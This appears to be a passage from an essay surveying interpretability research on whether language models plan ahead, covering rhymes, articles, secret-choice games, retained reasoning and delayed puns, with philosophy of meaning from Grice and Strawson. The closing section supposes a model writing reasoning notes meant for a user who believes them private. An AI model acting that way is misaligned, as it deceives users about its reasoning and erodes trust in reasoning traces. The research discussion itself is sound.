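Finding a later word in a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that counts in twos from 0. A linear probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. Information can also be decodable (readable by a probe) without affecting the output, as with the two meanings of a pun.

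Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by its effects. A model plans for a word if it has an internal representation of that word with both of these effects:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word later, beyond the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that make the planned word fit.

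When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is probably no backward planning.

The cartographer joke would meet the full definition if a representation of "projection" led the model to choose both the cartographer and the punchline. If the model picked the cartographer first and found the punchline afterwards, it did not plan the joke in this sense, even if the joke is good.

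### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires the model to account for only one word beyond the next. The expected completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". The model has to write "an" first, which is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel.

Five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all reliably wrote "a" when it was the right article. "A" is more common than "an" in English, and the 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote it every time, even where "an" was correct. The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an" when it was correct, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

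The smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a related test, models below 14B parameters could calculate how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off features of this kind, models wrote the correct "an" less often. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the activity of these features by five made it much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. The changes hardly affected "a", which a model can write by default without representing the noun.

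Hanna and Ameisen consider two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" feature might directly make the model more likely to write "an", just because the two words often occur together. When they froze all the other features so that this one could only act directly, most of its effect on "an" disappeared. The second is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case there is nothing to plan. They answer that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", which is much harder to see as a single unit.

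Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions with an obvious answer, such as "an elephant", and steered the model towards another answer, such as "a whale". In all 23 models, the article shifted with the noun. Each prompt began with two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an", which may have helped the smaller models.

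They also tested a question about seven keys, four of them lost, where the model should answer that there "are 3" left. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. The change of verb alone doesn't explain the change of number, because the model never went on to write "1" when the researchers typed "is" into the prompt themselves. The steering must therefore have affected the number in some other way, as it would if it had changed a planned answer. The effect was this large for only some questions, and on average steering rarely changed the number.

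### Couplets in open models

Only Anthropic can look inside Claude, so other researchers have run the rhyming experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them write the second. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the sound it needed from the end of the first line. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

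The network did represent the sound at the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

Backward planning also requires the words leading up to the new rhyme to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that a model had written with and without steering and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new sound while it supplied an ending. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after those it had written under steering, so the new words had not made the rhyme noticeably easier to reach.

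Some couplets showed planning over a few words. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". But these features appeared in a small minority of the couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes built a whole phrase around the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

Maar and colleagues are more positive. They steered their 23 models from one group of rhymes to another. For each group, they averaged the activations $h$ at one token over 85 first lines, and the difference between the averages gave the steering vector. To steer from "-ing" towards "-ight", for instance, they would add

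$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{ight}} - \bar h_{\text{ing}}\big)$$

to the activations at the end of a first line that rhymes with "-ing". After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. By itself, this is weak evidence of a plan. A model that improvises also can get the rhyme sound only from that word. Changing the activations there may have much the same effect as replacing "wing" with "light" in the prompt.

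Another test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence about planning. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new ending. For example, they cut "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick", along with the first line, so the model could no longer see that the ending should rhyme with "brick". Every model still chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. When a model had been steered toward a different rhyme while writing the line, its new ending fit that rhyme about as often as the new endings of ordinary lines fit theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested plan in this way, including the smallest, at 1 billion parameters.

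But the subject of the poem could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, so the second may mention the moon or a lamp and end naturally in "light", even if the model had not chosen a rhyme before starting the line. Steering could also carry over the subject, because lines that end in "-ight" tend to share subject matter as well as a sound.

### Information at the line break

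In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the rhyme can be decoded and whether models use it. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. If the model prepares the rhyme there, the probes should do better at that point than at the first word of the new line. The probes did better at the line break in Gemma models of every size and in the largest Qwen and Llama models. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the difference was too small to be reliable. The result is specific to verse. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but in ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

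Next, Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. They took pairs of first lines with different last words, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". If a model gets the rhyme from its activations at the line break, copying those activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run should make it rhyme with "fear".

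Patching the line break produced the other rhyme in 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, but in 7% or less in the other 13 models. In Llama's 70B model, for example, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but patching there produced the other rhyme in only 2% of lines. Patching the last word of the first line did so in 75%, so the model took its rhyme from that word.

In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line in the early layers, and on the line break from around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another. All the patching results rest on only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions for each. The researchers have good evidence that Gemma plans forward from the line break, but they measured only how each completion ended, not whether the words before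 the rhyme prepare for it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find one. In one experiment, he steered Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break and let it write the next line. "Around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the steering had no detectable effect on the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's rhyme on "-out".

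This could mean only that Jacopin had steered with the wrong features. He chose features that promote a particular word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished rhyme. So he also ran a patching experiment, which needs no features, on Gemma 2 2B. He used pairs of poems that first differed at the last word of the third line, and replaced all the activations at the line break after that word in one poem with those from the other.

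With the patch, the fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. Chance could easily explain this difference, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. However, Jacopin patched only the line break. If the model kept the rhyme at the last word of the third line, as most of Ma and Rui's models did, the patch would not have changed it.

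### How far the studies disagree

The verdicts range from planning in every model to no plan at all, but the studies looked in different places and asked different questions.

| Study | Models | Where a change altered the rhyme | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples they give |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line, in the larger models | Little sign, except in short phrases |
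| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line in all; line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, in all |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line in all but the smallest; line break only in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Only close to the rhyme word itself | Not measured |

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the line break from the word before it. Maar and colleagues' universal result concerns the last word of the first line, while Jacopin's negative result concerns the line break, so a small model could produce both. Studies of open models largely agree that few models depend on the line break.

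Size explains only part of the difference between models. Gemma 2 9B depends on the line break and Llama's 70B model doesn't, so the design or training of the Gemma models must also play a part. Size also affects how well a model rhymes. Patching the last word of the first line produced the other rhyme in 1% of lines for the smallest Qwen model and 76% for the largest. A model that seldom rhymes can't provide much evidence of planning a rhyme, so we can't tell from its failure whether it could plan something easier. The best evidence for a planned line still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin takes to be at least a hundred times larger than his own models.

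The layout of the prompt can also determine whether a test appears to find planning. In an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin used poems that stopped just before the rhyme word. Steering worked at the last token of the prompt, and he reported replicating Claude's planning site. In July 2026 he added a correction noting that the last token comes directly before the rhyme, so steering there may only raise the probability of the next word. In Claude, steering had worked at the line break, several words earlier.

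The studies still disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues report it in Qwen models, while Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets by the same family, so the difference must lie in the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they checked whether its earlier words helped produce that rhyme. Such strong steering could easily hide a small effect from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive but also makes it easier to mistake a shared subject for preparation.

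Combining the methods could settle this. Ma and Rui's pairs, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", change the sound of the first line but hardly change its subject. An experimenter could have a model complete both versions, then delete the first line and the last word and see whether the remaining words still lead to different rhymes. If they do, the subject can't explain the difference.

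### From rhymes to punchlines

The couplet experiments show that a model that produces one token at a time can represent a later word and choose earlier words to suit it, which removes one objection to planned jokes. The definition of latent planning also applies to jokes, since a punchline, like a rhyme, has to fit what came before, but a model that plans rhymes doesn't necessarily plan jokes.

A rhyme is due at a known place, and the first line determines its sound. The prompt also specified "a rhyming couplet". A request for a joke calls for a punchline but doesn't determine which one. In the herb garden conversation, which called only for gardening advice, the model wrote "thyme will fill the gap". To plan a pun there, the model would have had to come up with the goal of making one as well as a way to reach it.

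Planning also seems to develop separately for each task. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model can plan ahead to write "an accountant" but hardly plan its couplets. Maar and colleagues found that different attention heads carried the plan in rhyming and in answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that a model learns to plan where planning helps it in training. In pretraining, failing to plan often does little harm, because a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the human text and can then easily predict the noun.

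When a model trains on its own output, it has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in chat models than in the same models before post-training. Jokes are probably a small part of both pre-training and post-training, so a model could be good at planning rhymes and still write punchlines without planning them.

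Puns also depend more on the exact word than rhyming poems do. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, adding "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "a timid hare". That substitution works in a poem about a small animal, but a joke about a cartographer that relies on "projection" fails if "mapping" replaces it. Open models seem to plan for sounds better than for particular words. When Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other, the probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

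Even a model that plans the exact word might plan for only one of its meanings. It could choose early to end on "projection" because it is writing about maps, and the word's link with marriage could be an accident.

An experimenter could adapt the rabbit experiment to test for a planned pun. She would ask a model many times for a two-sentence joke about a failed marriage, and pick out the runs that end in "projection". In these, she would look for features that represent "projection" before the model names an occupation, suppress them, and let it write the joke again. If the model had planned the punchline, cartographers and others who suit the word, such as psychoanalysts, should become rarer. If it had found the punchline after naming the occupation, the occupations should stay the same and only the endings should change. For comparison, she would rerun the jokes with an unrelated feature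 suppressed, because the model may pick another occupation by chance.

Adding the "projection" features to other jokes would be a useful further test, but the model might write "projection" straight away, as Jacopin found with "around". A joke should count only if the word first appears at the end and the setup has changed to suit it.

A version of the accountant test would also work with some riddles. One old riddle is "What do you call an alligator in a vest?", and the answer is "an investigator". To rule out recall, the experimenter would need new riddles in which the pun takes "an" and the obvious serious answer takes "a". If a model writes "an", and suppressing the features for the pun makes it write "a" instead, then it had planned at least one word ahead to fit the punchline.

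"Thyme will tell" requires about as much foresight as the accountant test, because the rest of the idiom is only a word or two beyond "thyme". A 14B model can plan that far ahead in the test, although getting from "an" to "accountant" doesn't require thinking of a joke. A plan that began with "thyme will fill the gap", ten turns earlier, would have to reach much further than the longest plans in the couplet experiments, which cover a single line of verse.

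## Jokes that pay off many turns later

If "thyme will fill the gap" was the setup for "thyme will tell", something had to connect the two across ten turns about slugs and drainage. The model could have written the plan in its reasoning text before the first reply, or represented the later pun in its activations while it wrote the setup and drawn on those activations at the end. Or the model had no plan and the joke is only a callback, because the earlier "thyme" made a pun likely when the network processed the conversation again to answer whether the bed would thrive.

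### Thinking of an object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a chatbot that plays the first part. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, but it doesn't pick one and stick to it, as a person would. It generates each answer to fit the answers before it. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits them all. If the guesser has it generate that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which wouldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

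*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents the game as a classroom exercise, compares this with a "surprise" version that the physicist John Wheeler described. In that version, the people answering have not agreed on an object, and each answer only has to be compatible with the earlier ones. The guesser can't tell the difference, so consistent answers are not evidence that there was an object, just as a punch line that fits its setup is not evidence of a plan.

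The chatbot's behaviour follows from a point Shkolnikov (2026) makes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*: the state of a standard language model depends only on its weights and the tokens it has processed. Suppose the user writes "secretly choose a number between 1 and 10" and the model replies "DONE". Every run with those words is then in the same state. If one run later gives 3 and another gives 7, the difference must have arisen after "DONE", when the system sampled the answer.

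This argument rules out a secret that differs from run to run, but the shared state could still contain a strong leaning towards 7. Similarly, a model could lean towards "thyme will tell" in every conversation that begins with thyme and a bare strip. Whether such a leaning counts as a plan depends on how strong it is and whether it affects what the model writes before the pun.

### Whether models hold an unstated choice

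Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simple sum. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. A model with exactly one number in mind should produce rates of "yes" that add up to 1:

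$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, so they denied almost every number. Three models came within 0.2 of the right total, but that doesn't prove they had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of about 1.1 with ten numbers to choose from but 2.2 with three, which is roughly what it would be if the model had chosen two numbers. When the researchers made its sampling almost deterministic, it answered yes to 7 about 90% of the time and seldom to anything else. A player who had chosen 7 would answer in much the same way, but so would a model that simply favours 7.

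In a longer game, models answered questions about an object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini after about 41. Someone with an object in mind can simply compare it with the elephant, but a model without one has to make each answer consistent with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. Still, a ten-turn joke requires far fewer consistent answers than these models managed, so a model could keep such a conversation coherent without having decided anything in advance.

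Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly select one of ten numbers. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns. Reasoning before answering raised the rate of change from 38% to 54% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but lowered it from 100% to 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no belief to drift, since each question adds text and the answer shows only which number the model favours after reading the question.

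In Shkolnikov's experiments, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B spread their answers over all ten options when told to choose one secretly. When the context contained the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift fell to practically zero. In another version, the model first picked an option at random and Shkolnikov added the pick to the transcript. The models then kept to it in about 99% of cases. Models can therefore stick to a choice very reliably once it is in their context.

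### Writing the plan down

Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could play twenty questions properly by recording the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or by putting it into the visible conversation in coded form. Reasoning text can serve as the hidden monologue if the system keeps it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues write that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns, citing OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2025. Developers can change this, and products may differ, so anyone investigating a joke needs to find out what that system kept at the time.

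Baldelli and colleagues tested how much the difference matters. In hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. The researchers had a model host the game for four turns, then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and denied the rest. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each model passed.

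| | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

In most cases, a short private note worked about as well as the full reasoning. The system updated the note on each turn and usually kept it under 100 tokens. Qwen3 32B did badly at playing a patient, partly because it tended to give the illness away. A model with a planned joke could fail in the same way, by explaining the punch line in advance.

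The researchers also prove that a model without private notes can't play hangman properly. Suppose the transcript fits two words and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The model's probabilities for its reply are the same whichever word it has supposedly chosen, so they can't be right for both. The proof applies only if the secret could be either word. A model that always chose the same word in a given situation could play consistently without notes, just as one that always favours 7 could pass the number test.

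In the garden example, the reasoning before the first reply might include the line "bring the thyme back at the end". If the system discards this reasoning before the second turn, the note may still have shaped the setup, but it can't remind the model to deliver the payoff. No trace of it survives in the activations either, because the network recomputes those from the remaining text. The model would then have to rediscover the joke from the words "thyme will fill the gap".

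Written plans also help in longer stories. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, cut off book summaries just before an early detail paid off, such as Sir Henry's missing boot in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which was used to give the hound his scent. Models wrote the next sentence, and another model scored it 1 if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and 0.91 with a written list of setups, triggering events and payoffs.

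The list specified the payoff, so the improvement shows that GPT-4.1-mini can follow a written plan but doesn't show that it can devise one. The lower score doesn't show that it forgot the setup, because a different but good payoff could count as neutral.

### What activations can carry

When a language model processes a new token, it uses the activations of earlier tokens. Each of those activations depends only on the text up to its own token, so later turns don't change it. If the model represented "thyme will tell" while it wrote the first reply, that representation would still be available ten turns later. The model would also produce it again if it reprocessed the text from the start.

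An earlier activation can help with a later word even if the network didn't prepare it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call it "pre-caching" when the network computes something that is no use for the current prediction but will help with a later one, and "breadcrumbs" when whatever helps now also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained models with a method that didn't reward preparing for later tokens. They found clear pre-caching in an artificial task. In ordinary language, the results looked more like breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

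A representation of "time" in the first reply could easily be a breadcrumb. It fits the sentence about a gap in a young flower bed and happens to be useful ten turns later for the pun "thyme will tell". Finding it there would not be evidence that the model was already planning the pun.

Most experiments also involve short distances. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that activations at a paragraph break in Llama 3.2 3B often reveal the broad topic of the next paragraph, but found only weak evidence of anything further ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens of a model's reasoning from its activations. Except in tasks with a regular pattern, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only for the next two steps. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the distance depends on the task, with short horizons for an artificial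 grammar and longer ones for finding a path.

The study that looked furthest ahead, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used 2,000 stories from four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. A language model divided each story into its main events, about 12 on average, and labeled each event by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of the coming events from the activations. They did better than guesses based on how common each type was for at least four events ahead, about a third of an average story.

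But a careful reader can also guess that two quarrelling brothers will eventually make up or part, so Jung and colleagues trained other predictors on only the text of the story so far. The probes were clearly more accurate than these predictors only for the next event. Further ahead, the activations may add nothing to what the text already suggests. Even a perfect prediction that a relationship will change four events later would be much less specific than a punch line.

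The researchers also steered one model, OLMo, towards events between characters, and it wrote a larger share of them. But they steered it at every token, so the result doesn't show that a representation at one point in a story shapes an event much later. None of these studies looked for a particular phrase ten turns ahead.

### A hundred messages that say "hi"

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests in which the user sent only the word "hi", over and over. Anthropic had tried this informally on earlier models. Claude Opus 4 listed fun facts about each number, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos Preview typically spent about seven turns remarking on the pattern, then chose some way to amuse itself and the user, often a story, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. Many of these conversations reached a foreshadowed climax at a round number.

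Anthropic prints several summaries that Mythos Preview wrote. One story has two ducks, an orchestra, a shelf of prime numbers with names such as Gerald and Maureen, and a burning candle that goes out at the hundredth message. Another has a golden retriever in a necktie and a "milestone roadmap" with a haiku at turn 15, a screenplay at turn 20 and "Transcendence" at turn 50. The ceremony takes place at turn 49, and the replies then become shorter and quieter.

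The roadmap is a plan in the ordinary sense. But judging by the summary, it was part of the conversation, so the network could process it again on every turn, like the secret choice that Shkolnikov wrote into the context. It also specified very little beyond a title and a number, so the model could have decided what Transcendence involved when it got there.

The candle needed even less planning. A burning candle has to go out eventually, and the hundredth message is an obvious moment for it. The model could have introduced the candle at turn 20 as decoration and found a use for it only at turn 100, and the reader would still feel that the ending had been coming all along.

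Long stories also contain many details that could turn into foreshadowing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a story has 20 loose details and that each has a 10% chance of fitting into the climax. The chance that at least one of them fits is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Readers will remember the candle that went out and forget the details that never came up again. People who write serials can also pick up an old detail because it suits the new chapter, which makes the payoff deliberate even though the setup was not.

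Anthropic does not report rerunning the story from the middle, which would show how much the earlier text determined the ending. If the experimenter restarted it a hundred times from turn 20 and the candle nearly always went out at the hundredth message, the text up to turn 20 would have largely determined the ending. If the candle usually kept burning and something else happened to Gerald and Maureen, readers would mostly be seeing the foreshadowing in hindsight.

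### Testing the herb garden

An experimenter could study the thyme joke the same way. She would fix the user's messages in advance, then restart the conversation 1,000 times just after "thyme will fill the gap", letting the model write all its later replies each time. She would then count how many runs end on a pun about thyme.

If only 30 of the 1,000 runs end on the pun, the model had not settled on the joke when it wrote the setup, because all the runs start from the same state and the other 970 ended differently. If 900 do, something in the text so far strongly favours the pun, but this could be a habit of answering "Will it thrive?" with "thyme will tell". She could check by changing the last question to whether the bed needs watering on Sundays. A model that had settled on the joke, in Bratman's sense, should try to work it in another way, whereas a pun that came from habit should disappear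 along with the original question.

Next, she would replace the setup with a neutral sentence, "creeping thyme will cover the bare strip", and run the rest again. If the closing pun appears just as often, the earlier wording made no difference and the mention of thyme was enough. If the pun appears much less often, the last line depends on the first one, so it is a callback.

A test that begins after the setup cannot show that the model wrote the setup to prepare a later joke. The experimenter could type a setup such as "thyme will fill the gap" into the model's reply herself, which is called prefilling. If the system has discarded the model's reasoning, the text is the same whoever wrote the sentence, and so are the probabilities of everything that follows. The later turns can show that the setup leads to the pun, but to learn whether the pun was a reason for the setup, she has to examine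 how the model came to write the setup.

Reasoning text is the easiest place to look for a plan to make a joke later. Suppose that in some runs it contains the note "bring the thyme back at the end". The experimenter could remove the note and have the model write its first reply again. If "thyme will fill the gap" then appears less often, the plan helped produce the setup. If the system keeps reasoning text between turns, she could also leave the first reply unchanged and delete the note before the last turn. If fewer runs then end on the pun, the model was relying on the note to return to the joke. If just as many do, the model can make the joke without it.

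Deleting any text might change the replies, so she should also try replacing the note with an equally long one about slugs and compare the results. She could also change "thyme" in the note to "sage". If the model then ends by calling its recommendations "sage advice", the note almost certainly guides the ending.

If the reasoning contains no such note, any plan would have to be in the activations. Testing for one requires an open model and features that represent the payoff. The experimenter would suppress those features while the model writes its first reply and count how often it still writes "thyme will fill the gap" rather than something plainer.

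Suppressing the feature for "tell", or for the whole idiom "time will tell" if the model has one, is a better test than suppressing "time". "Time will fill the gap" already has a double meaning, so suppressing "time" would probably make the sentence rarer even without a later joke, which would suggest a spontaneous pun in the first reply. "Tell" and the idiom have nothing to do with filling a gap. If suppressing one of them makes the setup rarer and suppressing an unrelated idiom doesn't, the model shaped the earlier sentence around the later joke. This would be backward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen define it, across ten turns instead of one line of verse.

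She would need many runs to detect such an effect. If suppression lowers the share of replies with the setup from 60% to 50%, the difference could easily be due to chance with 50 runs of each kind. With 500 of each, the same difference would be more than three standard errors. Finding no difference would be less informative than finding one, because she might have suppressed the wrong features, as Jacopin may have done when he looked for rhymes at the line break.

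## Jokes and allusions that a reader may miss

A delayed joke depends on something later in the text, but a joke planted to see whether the user notices it succeeds only if she does. If the model wrote that April is a cruel month to plant lilacs so that she might think of Eliot, it must have represented her in some way as a reader who might. Philosophers have described purposes of this kind in detail for human speakers, starting with remarks made openly.

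### Meaning something by a remark

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles, but nobody means anything by them. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and the conductor means this by ringing. Another of his examples of the second use is wordplay. Someone remarks that Smith couldn't get on without his "trouble and strife", which is rhyming slang for "wife".

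Grice reached his analysis of the second kind of meaning by rejecting simpler ones. Intending an audience to believe something isn't enough to mean it. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. It also isn't enough to add that he must intend the audience to recognise his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise this intention, but he hasn't told her anything, because the head is enough to convince her by itself.

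Grice found the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, Mr. X will be suspicious, as he would be if he had come across the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will affect him in that way only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, sets out the resulting analysis as three intentions. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

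- to produce a certain response in an audience,
- the audience to recognise that intention, and
- this recognition to be at least part of the audience's reason for the response.

Together these make up a communicative intention. Grice did not think people consciously go through these steps whenever they speak. We usually judge what someone intends from the context, which is how we know that a man calling for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. So even if a network could have a communicative intention, researchers shouldn't expect to find three separate plans in it. They should look for wording that depends on the reader, and that changes if she couldn't respond or couldn't tell that the remark was deliberate.

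### An open joke

"Thyme will tell" is an open joke, because the word is plainly odd and nothing about its purpose is hidden. Amusement, the obvious response to aim for, fits the third clause badly. A pun, like the photograph, can have its effect without anyone recognizing an intention behind it. A misprint on a seed packet may make a gardener laugh, perhaps all the more because nobody meant it. Grice also required the response to be something the audience can control, or nearly so. If a certain grunt automatically made someone blush, he wouldn't say that the grunt meant anything. Amusement raises the same problem, because people can't simply decide to find a pun funny.

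The intended response is better understood as treating the word as a joke, with laughter as a further effect. A user who thinks "thyme" is a spelling mistake corrects it in her head and reads on. If she looks for a second reading, she does so because she thinks the writer wanted her to, as the third clause requires. Writers sometimes make sure that readers recognize this intention by adding "pun intended", much as Strawson's speakers add "That was a warning" to a remark that the hearer might take some other way.

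A simple experiment could test whether a model intends its reader to recognise a pun. The user mentions that the app she reads the replies in has been replacing ordinary words with the names of herbs all morning, so "Thyme will tell" would look like a software fault. A writer who wanted her to recognise the joke would drop it or mark it as deliberate, whereas a model that puns merely because thyme has come up should still make the pun without marking it. Mentioning herbs might itself encourage herb puns, so the experimenter would compare the result with a version in which the user says the app had the same fault last week but now works properly.

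### A joke left for the reader to find

In the philosophy paper *Ex Ante Allusions*, Holt (2015) argues that a writer can allude to a work that doesn't exist yet. His one confirmed case is a 2003 novel by a "relatively unknown writer named Jason Holt". The novel's title alludes to the plot of another novel that came out six years later, and the evidence that the novelist intended this is a footnote that reads "Personal communication". The paper's author is also named Jason Holt, but the main text never remarks on it, so a reader who doesn't check the author's name will miss the joke and take this for an ordinary example.

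Holt presumably did this on purpose, and Grice's clauses fit it fairly easily. Holt would want readers to be amused, to realise that he had set the joke up, and to be amused partly because they realise this. He didn't announce the joke, but he wasn't hiding it from anyone who looked. The risk that readers would miss it doesn't count against this reading, because Grice thought that a speaker who relies on recognition must assume only that it has some chance of making the difference, and must not regard the response as certain without it.

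The lilac remark could be a joke of this sort. Kinsley's *Anatomy of Allusion* (2008), an exchange of letters in a literary journal, compares such echoes with plagiarism. Both repeat someone else's words without acknowledgement, but a plagiarist hopes the reader won't recognise them, while an alluding writer hopes she will. A model that reproduces Eliot's wording because April and lilacs have come up, without representing what the reader might make of it, is neither plagiarising nor alluding.

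### A purpose the reader must not discover

A writer who plants an allusion to Eliot as a test wants the user to catch it, but doesn't want her to realise that anyone is checking. If she knew, she would search every reply for quotations, and her success would reveal little about what she normally notices. The purpose of testing her therefore fails Grice's second clause, because the writer intends her not to recognise it.

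Strawson showed that all three clauses can hold without communication if the person conceals something. In his example, a man arranges convincing-looking evidence for a claim where another man is bound to see it. He knows he is being watched as he does this, but the watcher doesn't realise that he knows. The watcher sees that the evidence is fake and that the man wants him to believe the claim. He trusts the man not to want this unless the claim is true, so he believes it. The man intended the watcher to believe the claim, to recognise that intention, and to be persuaded by recognising it. Yet he hasn't told the watcher anything, because the watcher thinks he discovered the intention without the man's knowledge.

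A language model could in principle do the same. Suppose a chat product displays the model's reasoning text, and the user takes it for private notes. She opens it and finds "slip in some Eliot, she might enjoy it". She spots the cruel April and is amused, partly because the model seems to have taken trouble to amuse her. If the model wrote the note for her to find, all three of Grice's clauses could hold. But she would wrongly believe that the model had not meant her to see the note.

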